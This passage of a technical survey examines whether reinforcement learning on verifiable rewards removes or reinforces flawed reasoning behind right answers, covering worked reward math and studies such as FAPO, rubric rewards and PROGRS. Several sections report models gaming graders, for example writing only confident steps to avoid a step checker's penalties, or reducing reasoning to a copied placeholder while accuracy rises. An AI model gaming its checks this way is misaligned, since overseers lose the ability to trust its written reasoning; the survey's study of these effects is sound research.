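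Researchers have to change a state to learn what it does. In one experiment, Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit", according to a description of its internal state. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt a state from each version, and pushed the model's internals in the direction of the difference between the two. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. If the original description had been wrong, the predicted change would probably not have happened. The experiment in section one that swapped Texas for California uses the same logic.

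Such an intervention gives evidence of what caused a decision, but it doesn't settle how to describe that cause. In another test, researchers changed a description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalized", and the model's choices changed. They took this as evidence about what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld point out that the state might equally represent the task instructions, and the model would react the same way. These interventions also take a lot of expert work for each prompt. The Texas feature came from a more readable substitute model that imitates the original, although the researchers did measure the effect on the original.

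The result of any intervention is also harder to interpret when the original answer was right, because more than one piece of evidence often supports a right answer. Suppose a photograph shows both a horse and a copyright tag. If the classifier still answers "horse" after someone removes the tag, it may never have used the tag, or it may have used the tag at first and the animal once the tag was gone. A test is usually more informative if the suspected cue points to a wrong answer, as with the tag on the Ferrari. Pfungst did much the same when he made sure that the questioner didn't know the answer.

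### The methods compared

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss when the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation (CIR) | Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning | An invalid step that the answer really does depend on, or an unstated cue that steers the reasoning |
| Sufficiency of reasoning | Whether the text leads a reader to one answer without the question | A false rule that happens to give the right result |
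| Confidence at successive cuts | Whether the model settled on its answer early | Flaws in reasoning whose confidence builds gradually |
| Planted hint | Whether the text mentions a cue that the experimenter chose | Whether the model would have given the same right answer without the hint |
| Deleting a cue over many runs | The smallest share of right answers that the cue must have influenced | Which answers those were, and any influence on answers that would have been right anyway |
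| Heatmap | Where in the input the evidence for a decision lies | Cues with no distinct location, such as blur, and cues absent from the pictures inspected |
| Sorting heatmaps into groups | Strategies that a classifier uses repeatedly | Rare strategies, and whether a common one is legitimate |
| English description of an internal state | A guess about what the state represents | Whether the state played any part in the decision |
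| Changing an internal state | Whether the state affects the answer | Other routes by which the model reaches the same answer |
| Adding the cue to a case with a different answer | Whether the cue can override the proper evidence | Shortcuts that nobody thought to test |

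## Does feedback on outcomes remove the flaw or reinforce it?

When a model reaches right answers by bad reasoning, the easiest correction is to keep training it on whether its answers are right. RLVR does this, and it gives right answers the same reward whether the reasoning behind them is sound or flawed. One view is that such training reinforces the flaw along with the right answer. The opposing view is that bad reasoning leads to wrong answers more often than good reasoning does, so rewarding right answers gradually removes it.

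### Two solutions with the same answer

Take a single problem. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the model writes solution $y$ before training, $\pi(y)$ the probability afterwards, and $R(y)$ the reward. A common aim of training is to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the model has not changed and grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Developers include this penalty so that training doesn't ruin the model's existing abilities, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

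*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of what the best policy looks like. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a term $\lambda\left(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\right)$, differentiate with respect to $\pi(y)$ and set the result to zero:

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

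$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies each starting probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. For any two solutions,

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\; e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}.$$

If the reward depends only on the answer and both solutions give the same answer, the exponent is zero and the ratio does not change.

Suppose 30% of a model's solutions to a problem reach the right answer through sound reasoning, 20% reach it through flawed reasoning, and 50% reach a wrong answer. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.25, training multiplies the probability of every solution with a right answer by $e^4$, or about 54.6, before rescaling.

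| Solution | Before | Before × factor | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 30% | 0.3 × 54.6 = 16.4 | 58.9% |
| Flawed, right answer | 20% | 0.2 × 54.6 = 10.9 | 39.3% |
| Wrong answer | 50% | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1.8% |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 98.2%, but flawed solutions still make up 40% of the right answers, so they become almost twice as common. A different $\beta$ would change the accuracy but not this share.

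This result assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the model can adjust its solutions to one problem without affecting any other. Real training stops after a limited number of steps and uses one set of parameters for thousands of problems.

It also assumes the penalty, which many developers drop. DAPO, a widely used training recipe, leaves it out to encourage exploration, as Chen, He and Zhao (2026) note in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*. Without it, any mixture of solutions with right answers earns the full reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine how many of them are flawed. Whichever of these solutions the model writes more often tends to become more common still, because training reinforces it more often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this narrowing to the goal of maximizing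 average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. A flaw that starts out rare may then fade and a common one may take over, because training favors the more common solution whether or not it is flawed.

### The case for indirect correction

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, defend the opposite view with a theorem. Let $s$ be the share of a model's solutions with sound reasoning. Let $a$ be the probability that a sound solution ends in the right answer, and $g$ the probability that an unsound one does. The average reward is then $\mu = sa + (1-s)g$. The usual RLVR procedure subtracts this average from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of a solution.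 For large batches, the average advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-s)(a-g)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-s(a-g)}{\sigma}.$$

As long as $a$ is greater than $g$, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training makes sound reasoning more common even though nobody has graded the reasoning.

The theorem is compatible with the 40% in the example. If all the wrong answers there come from unsound reasoning, $s$ is 30%, $a$ is 100% and $g$ is 2 in 7, or about 29%. Sound solutions have an advantage of +1, while unsound ones average −0.43, which combines wrong solutions at −1 with flawed positives at +1. Sound reasoning grows from 30% to 58.9% of all solutions, as the theorem predicts. Flawed positives grow at the same rate because they have the same advantage. The theorem allows this because it concerns the share of sound reasoning among *all* solutions, not among those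 with right answers.

How the second share changes depends on $g$. In the example, training discards unsound solutions that fail and keeps those that succeed, so $g$ rises from 29% to 96%. Wen and colleagues expect $g$ to fall during training. That is plausible if a model learns general methods and can't keep a bad method only for the problems where it happens to work.

The fractions from section one show how much this matters. Crossing out the shared digit gives the right value for 4 of the 360 fractions with that pattern, while dividing works for all of them. Suppose a model chooses between the two methods with the same probabilities whatever the fraction. The ratio formula still applies, with each method's average reward in place of $R$. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the gain for the sound method depends on how often the flawed one succeeds:

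| Flawed method | How often it gives the right answer | Growth in the ratio of sound to flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing out, trained on all 360 fractions | 1% | 52 times |
| Tossing a coin between two options | 50% | 7.4 times |
| A rule with occasional exceptions | 90% | 1.5 times |
| Crossing out, trained only on the four lucky fractions | 100% | None |

Outcome feedback can therefore remove a bad method without anyone identifying it, but only if the training problems include enough cases where the method fails. The last row covers any shortcut that gives the right answer on every training problem. Rewarding Clever Hans for right answers would never have taught him to add, because his questioner always knew the sum.

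Wen and colleagues acknowledge that $a$ may not exceed $g$ on every problem. A model can have biases from its earlier training that happen to produce the right answer, and RLVR may then reinforce those biases. They suggest that such cases may need human feedback or guidance from solutions the model didn't write.

### Counting only soundly reasoned successes

The theorem was part of a dispute about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. Yue and colleagues (2025) had compared trained models with the *base models* they started from, using Pass@K, which section two called Pass@N. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up with or overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already contained the successful solutions and that training only made them more frequent.

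Wen and colleagues objected that Pass@K counts lucky answers. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of $K$ attempts has both a right answer and sound reasoning. If a model writes $G$ solutions, $C$ of them with right answers and $D$ of those with sound reasoning, then

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}.$$

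Each fraction is the probability that $K$ solutions drawn at random from the $G$ include no success. If 5 of 10 solutions have the right answer, and 3 of those 5 also have sound reasoning, Pass@2 is 1 − 10/45, or 78%, and CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

The study compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with a version trained by the DAPO recipe. A small reasoning model checked each solution three times, and the study reported results for solutions that passed at least one check, a majority or all three. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the trained model kept a clear lead in CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorized the answers.

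The effect was weaker or absent on other benchmarks. On MATH-500 and AMC problems, the base model could already find sound solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its training on only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

One of the base model's AIME solutions shows what the measure excludes. The problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on the hyperbola $x^2/20 - y^2/24 = 1$ and whose diagonals cross at the origin. It asks for the greatest number that is less than the square of the diagonal *BD* in every such rhombus. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square, for which the squared diagonal would be 960. It then placed a corner at $(a/2, a/2)$, where $a$ is the length of the diagonal. That corner is too far from the origin by a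 factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the two mistakes cancelled and the model got 480, the right answer, instead of 960.

The checking model is the weakest part of this evidence. Wen and colleagues inspected its verdicts by hand on some difficult problems, but it may well miss the same flaw in all three checks. More importantly, CoT-Pass@K can improve while the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stays the same. In the worked example, CoT-Pass@1 rises from 30% to 58.9%, but 40% of the right answers still come from flawed reasoning.

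### Does the flawed share fall during training?

Wen and colleagues also directly tracked the share of right answers with sound reasoning while repeating the DAPO training on about 17,000 mathematics questions. The average share rose steadily from the early steps, on both easy and hard questions. This supports indirect correction and conflicts with a strictly constant ratio, although the formula doesn't apply exactly because DAPO has no KL penalty.

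The improvement was slow. After 180 steps, the model got most of the easy questions right on nearly every attempt, yet a substantial fraction of the solutions still had flawed reasoning. Further training on those questions would do little to fix this. When every solution in a batch reaches the right answer, they all get the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them, even if some of the reasoning is flawed.

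Ding and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a preliminary study for their own training method. They tested three models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on the mathematics problems that DAPO uses. Qwen3-32B, acting as the monitor, flagged flawed reasoning in 20 to 40% of the right answers. They then trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with RLVR. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed close to 30%.

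Ding and colleagues also grouped problems by how often a model solved them. Flawed positives were common on problems the model rarely solved and much less common on those it usually solved. They interpret these groups as stages of learning and call flawed positives "stepping stones" to sound solutions. But they compared different problems at one point in time, and easy problems may have fewer flawed positives throughout training.

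The contrast between groups suggests how the overall share of right answers with flawed reasoning can stay flat while reasoning on individual problems improves. Suppose a model starts with 100 right answers, all to easy problems, and 30 have flawed reasoning. Later it solves 150 easy problems, 30 with flawed reasoning, and 50 hard ones, 30 with flawed reasoning. The flawed share on easy problems has fallen from 30% to 20%, yet the overall share is still 60 out of 200, or 30%. This could explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, but they also used different models and monitors, so it is hard to say how much.

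Ding and colleagues also tried giving flawed positives the same negative reward as wrong answers, again using Qwen3-32B to identify them. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose more gradually at first than with ordinary RLVR but ended clearly higher. Flawed positives seem to help a weak model at first, by giving it some right answers to learn from, but to hold it back later. If outcome feedback alone had been removing them efficiently, penalizing them should have made less difference.

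Reasoning sometimes gets worse during outcome training. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) studied models that reason about images as well as text. When only final answers were rewarded, the rate of inconsistency between a model's reasoning and its answer rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140, averaged over five benchmarks. Inconsistency is a narrower fault than unsound reasoning, since a false argument can be consistent with its answer. But a reader can't use the written reasoning to check an answer that doesn't follow from it.

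### Problems that share little with the rest

Indirect correction works only if what a model learns on one problem changes how it reasons on another. Chen, He and Zhao found many problems on which this doesn't seem to happen. They trained three small models on mathematics problems with RLVR and looked at the hard problems, which a model initially solved in fewer than 10% of attempts. They called a hard problem *unlearnable* if the model earned a reward for at least one right answer to it during training but still solved it in fewer than 10% of attempts at the end. Depending on the model, 17 to 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable in all three of its training runs, and the model improved as expected on 14 to 32%.

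A shortage of rewards did not explain the gap. It remained when Chen and colleagues arranged the batches so that each problem had one right solution for every seven wrong ones, reusing earlier right solutions where necessary. Removing the KL penalty didn't help either.

They then calculated the direction in which each problem's right solutions would push the model's parameters. If two problems push in similar directions, learning one tends to help with the other. The easy problems pushed in much the same direction, but each unlearnable problem pushed in a different direction from the easy problems and from the other unlearnable ones. The reasoning behind right answers to the unlearnable problems was often incoherent or wrong. Showing variations of these problems to the model, or presenting problems in order of difficulty, did not effectively improve it.

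The theorem's mechanism can do little in these cases. A right answer reached by a miracle step contains no method that would help with other problems, and better methods learned elsewhere seem not to transfer to these ones. The ratio formula doesn't describe these cases well either, because it predicts that the rewarded solutions will become dominant, but the success rate stayed low. When training continued for longer, the model suddenly started solving some of these problems while its performance on separate test problems fell, which looks more like memorizing the answers than learning to reason.

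The models had between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, so larger ones may have fewer such problems. Extensive further training on relevant text before RLVR made the directions for hard problems more like the rest, which suggests that the difficulty lies in what the model already knows by then.

### When the answer does not depend on the text

Wen and colleagues' theorem requires sound reasoning to succeed more often than unsound reasoning. If a model would give the same answer whatever it wrote, $a$ equals $g$ and the reward does not favor sound written reasoning over unsound. The two measures from section four help show how often this happens. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures whether the answer depends on the text, and the sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader can reach an answer from the text without seeing the question.

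When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 40 kinds of puzzle mentioned in section four, CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the puzzles with smaller gains. Puzzles with low CIR or SR before training also tended to have low values afterwards (rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.62 respectively), as one would expect if training mainly amplifies what the model already writes.

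On a task of rotating and cropping grids of numbers, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids. The reasoning collapsed most clearly in Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, on the number puzzle futoshiki. By the end of training, its entire reasoning was the phrase "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions.

The copy trained to answer without reasoning was about 5 points more accurate on average on the puzzles where both scores ended below 0.15, but 18 points less accurate on the others. Outcome training tended to produce useful, checkable reasoning where the model needed reasoning to succeed. The same happened on the hardest problems in MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The accuracy gain there was 45 points, so 50 is not a sharp threshold.

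Yu and colleagues also tested two remedies. For the first, they chose eight puzzles where both measures had ended near zero and used OpenAI's o3-mini to write step-by-step solutions. They trained the small model to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, without the final answers, and then applied ordinary RLVR.

| Examples before RLVR | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
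| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy ended at around 30% without examples and at roughly 50 to 63% with the larger sets. In the formula, the examples changed $\pi_0$, the starting probabilities that the reward multiplies. Outcome training has little good reasoning to amplify if a model hardly ever writes out its steps, but a few dozen examples were enough to change that.

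In the second remedy, Yu and colleagues changed $R$ by adding either the CIR or the SR score to the reward for a right answer. Both scores rose whichever one they added, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. Two solutions with the same answer could now earn different rewards, so the ratio of their probabilities no longer had to stay fixed. With $\beta$ at 0.25, a bonus of 0.25 for one would multiply its odds against the other by $e$, or about 2.7.

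A model might earn the SR bonus by copying the question into its reasoning, because a reader would then no longer need the original. Yu and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores after removing any restatement of the question, and SR still rose. But neither remedy checks whether the steps are valid, so the flawed rectangle solution from section four would earn the full SR bonus.

### When each side is right

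The ratio argument is the better guide when a model can learn a solution to one problem separately from the rest, or when a flawed method succeeds on every training problem, however many there are. The flaw then survives and becomes more common in absolute terms, because right answers become more common whether or not the reasoning behind them is sound. Indirect correction is the better guide when the same flawed method gives wrong answers elsewhere in the training set, the model already has a sound alternative, and its answers depend on which method it uses.

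Developers can influence some of these conditions by including problems on which a known bad method fails, asking for exact answers instead of offering two options, and supplying worked examples before RLVR begins. Choosing the problems is difficult if nobody has identified the flaw, because a training set can have thousands of questions and still contain none that expose it. For example, more rewards for correct labels on the tagged horse pictures in section four would not have trained the classifier to stop using the tag.

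## Does grading the reasoning steps cure it?

Process feedback can reward a sound solution more than a flawed one with the same answer, if something judges each step. People could do this, but training produces far too many solutions for them to read. Nearly all recent methods therefore use another model to grade the steps, and it misses some flaws.

### Two early studies

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato and colleagues, 2022) compared how the two kinds of feedback affected errors in both the reasoning and the final answers. According to the summary in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), training on outcomes needed few labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, while feedback on the steps substantially reduced the reasoning errors.

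Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people judge individual steps of written solutions, which produced the PRM800K labels mentioned in section three. They trained a process reward model on the labels and used it to rank sampled solutions, so that a system could return the highest-ranked one. Ranking can improve the answers a user sees, but it doesn't change the model that writes the solutions. The annotators also stopped at the first error in each solution, so the labels don't show whether a later step repaired it.

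### A penalty for flawed right answers

Ding and colleagues' full method, FAPO, penalises flawed positives less than their preliminary trial in section five did. The penalty's effect changes as the model improves.

They first trained a checker. They collected solutions with right answers from models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and had Qwen3-32B mark the first error in each one. They repeated this three times per solution and kept only the solutions where all three results agreed. They then trained the checker, a model with 4 billion parameters, on these labels using the reward described in section three.

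The checker then read the right answers of the model in training, and each solution received the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right answer, no flaw found} \\ 1-\lambda & \text{right answer, flaw found} \\ -1 & \text{wrong answer.} \end{cases}$$

With the default $\lambda = 1$, a flawed positive earns 0. Training compares each reward with the batch average, which is $p - w$ if a share $p$ of the batch is sound and a share $w$ is wrong. Training therefore encourages a flawed positive when wrong answers outnumber sound ones, and discourages it when the reverse is true.

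| Batch of eight solutions | Average reward | Flawed positive, compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | −0.50 | +0.50, so it becomes more likely |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | +0.25 | −0.25, so it becomes less likely |
| 6 sound, 2 flawed, none wrong | +0.75 | −0.75, so it becomes less likely |

A weak model can still learn from right answers it reached through flawed reasoning, but the penalty discourages them more as the model's accuracy rises. The last row also addresses the problem from section five that a model learns nothing from outcome feedback when every answer in a batch is right. The penalty still gives the flawed solutions in such a batch a lower reward than the sound ones.

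For other values of $\lambda$, the switch comes when $p/w$ passes $2/\lambda - 1$. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Ding and colleagues found that earlier switches worked better. Its score was 32.1 without a penalty, 34.6 when a flawed positive earned 1/3, 36.8 when it earned 0 and 39.6 when it earned −1/3. (The paper prints 1/3 and −1/3 as values of $\lambda$, but by its own formula they are the rewards left after subtracting a $\lambda$ of 2/3 or 4/3.)

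The main results come from Qwen2.5-32B, which they trained on mathematics problems with and without the penalty. Qwen3-32B judged which right answers were flawed.

| Test | Accuracy, outcome only | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share of right answers, outcome only | Flawed share of right answers, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
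| AMC | 85.0% | 91.6% | | |
| MATH | 72.8% | 74.6% | | |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.6% | 33.6% | | |
| GPQA (science) | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

On the AIME, the flawed share fell by more than half while accuracy rose. This probably overstates the improvement, because the judge, Qwen3-32B, had also labelled the checker's training data, so the penalty taught the model to avoid the flaws that Qwen3-32B detects. Ding and colleagues inspected 20 right answers per model and test by hand. Flawed positives fell from 4 to 2 on the 2024 AIME, from 1 to 0 on the 2025 AIME and from 10 to 7 on GPQA. These drops are consistent with the judge's result, but the counts are too small to show the size of the effect. The checker added less than 20% to the training time.

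### Flaws the checker cannot see

The worked example from section five shows how an imperfect judge affects such a penalty. In that example, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and $\beta$ was 0.25. Under outcome feedback, flawed solutions still made up 40% of the right answers.

Subtracting 0.5 from the reward of every flawed positive puts it halfway between right and wrong, as in FAPO's default. This lowers the factor by which training multiplies a flawed positive's starting probability from $e^4$ (54.6) to $e^2$ (7.4). If the checker finds only half of the flawed positives, the other half keep the factor of 54.6.

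| Solution | Before | After, checker sees every flaw | After, checker sees half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 30% | 89.2% | 71.0% |
| Flawed, right answer, visible to the checker | 20% or 10% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| Flawed, right answer, invisible to the checker | 0% or 10% | 0% | 23.7% |
| Wrong answer | 50% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| **Flawed share of right answers** | **40%** | **8%** | **27%** |

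In the last column, almost nine in ten of the remaining flawed positives are invisible. The invisible ones make up 23.7% of all solutions, up from 19.6% without any penalty, because they gain some of the probability that the visible ones lose.

A harsher penalty would hardly help. Even if it eliminated every solution with a flaw the checker can detect, solutions with flaws it can't detect would still make up 25% of the right answers. If the checker also wrongly penalises one in six sound solutions, the flawed share of right answers is 31% instead of 27%.

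The example assumes that solutions of each kind stay as visible as they were at the start, but grading may make the reasoning less candid (see section nine). The example also assumes that the model can drop visible flaws without changing how it produces invisible ones. If both come from the same habit, such as guessing when a derivation gets hard, penalising visible flaws could also reduce invisible ones.

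### Marking schemes as rewards

FAPO's checker has to infer what a good argument for each problem needs. The rubric reward in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* instead gives the grader a marking scheme for each problem.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, each worth ten points, for about 9,000 training problems. The researchers instructed it to list specific, observable actions that any valid method must include, rather than the steps of one method. They also designed the schemes to catch the six types of flaw from section two. In the prompt's sample problem, the solver must prove that four given points form a square. The solver may use the sides, the angles or the diagonals, but proving only that the four sides are equal can't earn full marks, because a rhombus also has four equal sides.

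Gemini next marked a large number of solutions against these schemes, and Qwen3-4B learned to predict the marks. For a predicted mark $s$ and Gemini's own mark $s^*$, its reward during reinforcement learning was

$$1 - \frac{|s - s^*|}{10}.$$

A prediction of 7 where Gemini gave 4 would earn 0.7. The small model then graded another copy of Qwen3-4B as it trained on the problems. The grade, divided by ten, replaced the usual reward for a right answer.

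After this training, 62.6% of the 2024 AIME problems (about 19 of 30) had at least one solution in 1,024 attempts with a right answer and verified reasoning, compared with 26.7% (about 8) after training on outcomes. When only the answer had to be right, the figures were about 84% and 58%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro verified the solutions, although it had also written the marking schemes and supplied the marks used to train the marker. To see whether this mattered, the researchers compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. Gemini passed 9 of the 304 solutions that the annotators had judged flawed and rejected 93 of the 555 they had judged sound.

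Gemini made only nine mistakes, but a problem counts as solved if just one of 1,024 attempts passes. Suppose a problem has 30 right answers with flawed reasoning and none with sound reasoning. If Gemini wrongly accepts each one with a probability of 9 in 304, the problem has a 59% chance of counting as solved. Both models' scores are therefore probably too high. These mistakes are unlikely to explain the difference between the models, since eight of the nine favoured the model trained on outcomes.

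The kinds of flaw changed too:

| Type of flaw | After outcome training | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%. The harmless slips in the last row became more common, probably because the model now wrote longer solutions with more places to slip. On the problem from section two about six rounds of reflections and shifts, for example, the model trained on marking schemes proved that two rounds return any point to its starting position, which is enough to answer the question. It then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in an unnecessary check. The model trained on outcomes had got the same problem right by luck. Both solutions are flawed positives, but only the one from the model trained on outcomes contains a decisive error.

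These counts leave out every flawed solution that Gemini gave full marks. The researchers excluded them because the rubric reward can't discourage a flaw that loses no marks. That is a fair reason for studying the others separately, but the 71% therefore describes only flaws the grader detected. Some flaws do go undetected. In a test of the trained marker, 17.6% of the solutions with ten out of ten were flawed.

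The human labels also suggest a smaller overall improvement. People judged 152 of 403 right answers from the outcome-trained model to be flawed (38%), and 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained model (33%). Rubric training produced more right answers with sound reasoning, 304 instead of 251, but no fewer with flawed reasoning. The researchers collected these labels to test Gemini and did not present them as a result of the training. Because the labels count mild flaws along with serious ones, they are compatible with a large fall in miracle steps, but they are hard to reconcile with a cure for flawed reasoning in general.

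It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the marking schemes. Gemini is much stronger than the model it helped to train, and it might have helped just as much by grading steps without a scheme. The researchers didn't test this because grading every step of about ten solutions would take around 200 calls to Gemini per problem, compared with one call to write a scheme.

### Step scores that reward the wrong thing

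A reward for good steps can teach a model to avoid difficult ones. Ding and colleagues rewarded a model according to the share of its steps that came before the first error the checker found. The model improved at first and then stalled. It had learned to write down only the steps it was very confident about, which left gaps in its reasoning. A solution with a missing step may contain nothing false for the checker to find.

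Step scores can also favour wrong solutions that read well. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a model must find the largest value of

$$\frac{wx + xy + yz}{w^2 + x^2 + y^2 + z^2}$$

for positive numbers. The model assumed that all four numbers are equal and answered 3/4. The true maximum is $(1+\sqrt{5})/4$, about 0.81. The solution was orderly and used plausible inequalities, and a process reward model gave it 0.736 out of 1. If the step score simply adds to the reward, this wrong solution gets a substantial bonus.

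Their method, PROGRS, uses step scores on wrong answers only to compare them with each other. For each problem, it calculates the average step score of the wrong solutions, $\bar{S}_{\text{wrong}}$, and sets

$$\tilde{S}_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if solution } i \text{ has the right answer} \\ S_i - \bar{S}_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if it has a wrong answer.} \end{cases}$$

It then adds a multiple of $\tilde{S}_i$ to the usual advantage from outcome feedback. In the example, the wrong solutions averaged 0.643, so the orderly one was left with 0.093. The bonuses of all the wrong solutions add up to zero. If every solution in the batch is wrong, outcome feedback can't distinguish between them, but the model can still learn which attempts were better. A further adjustment lowers the score of solutions whose step scores vary sharply within short stretches.

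PROGRS brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% for outcome-only training with twice as many attempts per problem. Without the subtraction, accuracy was 67.8%, so training with raw step scores did slightly worse than training without step scores. The gains were less consistent for a 7-billion-parameter model. PROGRS raised its MATH-500 score to 81.5%, above both outcome-only versions, but one of those versions beat it on the AMC, 66% to 57%.

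Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction only reduces noise and leaves the average update to the model unchanged. That would be true if they subtracted the same number from every solution, but they subtract it only from the wrong ones. This also widens the gap between right and wrong answers, so the outcome counts for more. Their own comparison fits this explanation. With four attempts per problem, subtracting one average from all solutions gave 63.8% on MATH-500, while subtracting it only from the wrong ones gave 74.1%.

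PROGRS keeps a badly calibrated step score from overriding the outcome. It does less about flawed positives, because solutions with right answers keep their raw step scores. A fluent but invalid solution with a right answer still gets its full bonus. The experiments measured only final answers, so they don't show whether PROGRS reduces flawed positives. That depends on whether the process reward model can tell them from sound solutions, which section three gives reason to doubt.

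### Mixing the two rewards

Another approach is to reward the steps and the answer together. Palandye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on school word problems from GSM8K, using several mixtures of the two rewards. The process reward was the share of a solution's steps whose calculation matched one in the reference solution, with a deduction for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. For 45 of the test questions, a judge also assessed whether the reasoning was valid.

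| Reward | Accuracy on 1,319 questions | Valid reasoning on 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | |
| Half process, half outcome | 57.4% | |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |

In the paper's measurements, rewarding only the steps produced the most right answers but the least valid reasoning, contrary to the abstract's claim that it also improved the validity of the steps. The untrained model's reasoning was valid 56% of the time, so rewarding only the steps and rewarding only the final answers both seem to have made the reasoning worse.

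A step earned credit if its number matched the reference, whether or not it followed from the step before. The model wrote long solutions that were sometimes repetitive and often contradictory, but it still earned credit for the calculations it got right. The matching calculations usually include the one that produces the final answer, so this "process" reward also depends a good deal on whether that answer is right, which may be why accuracy rose so much.

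Reasoning was much better when training included a small reward for the final answer, with 27 valid solutions out of 45 instead of 10. But each result comes from a single training run, and 45 questions is a small sample. The poor accuracy of the mixture with 10% process reward could easily be due to chance. The study is stronger evidence that matching numbers is a bad way to grade an argument than that any particular mixture is best.

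### Reasoning that another model can use

In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to reward reasoning for being both good and useful. One model, the planner, writes only the reasoning. A second, the executor, reads the problem and the reasoning and produces the answer or program. The executor never changes during training, so any improvement must come from the planner.

The planner's reward is

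$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q\,(p_1 - p_0).$$

Here $V$ is 1 if the executor succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $q$ is a quality score from 0 to 1. The executor's success rate is $p_1$ with the reasoning and $p_0$ without it. If $q$ is 0.8 and the reasoning raises the success rate from 20% to 70%, the second term adds 0.2. To train the model that supplies $q$, Han and colleagues copied good solutions to 6,000 mathematics and programming problems and planted errors in the copies, such as a dropped case or a wrong operation.

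The comparison with and without the reasoning resembles the truncation test in section four, and it gives little credit to text the executor didn't need. But when the executor can already solve a problem unaided, the difference is zero, so the quality of the reasoning doesn't affect the reward. When the reasoning lowers the success rate, the second term is negative, so a higher quality score lowers the reward.

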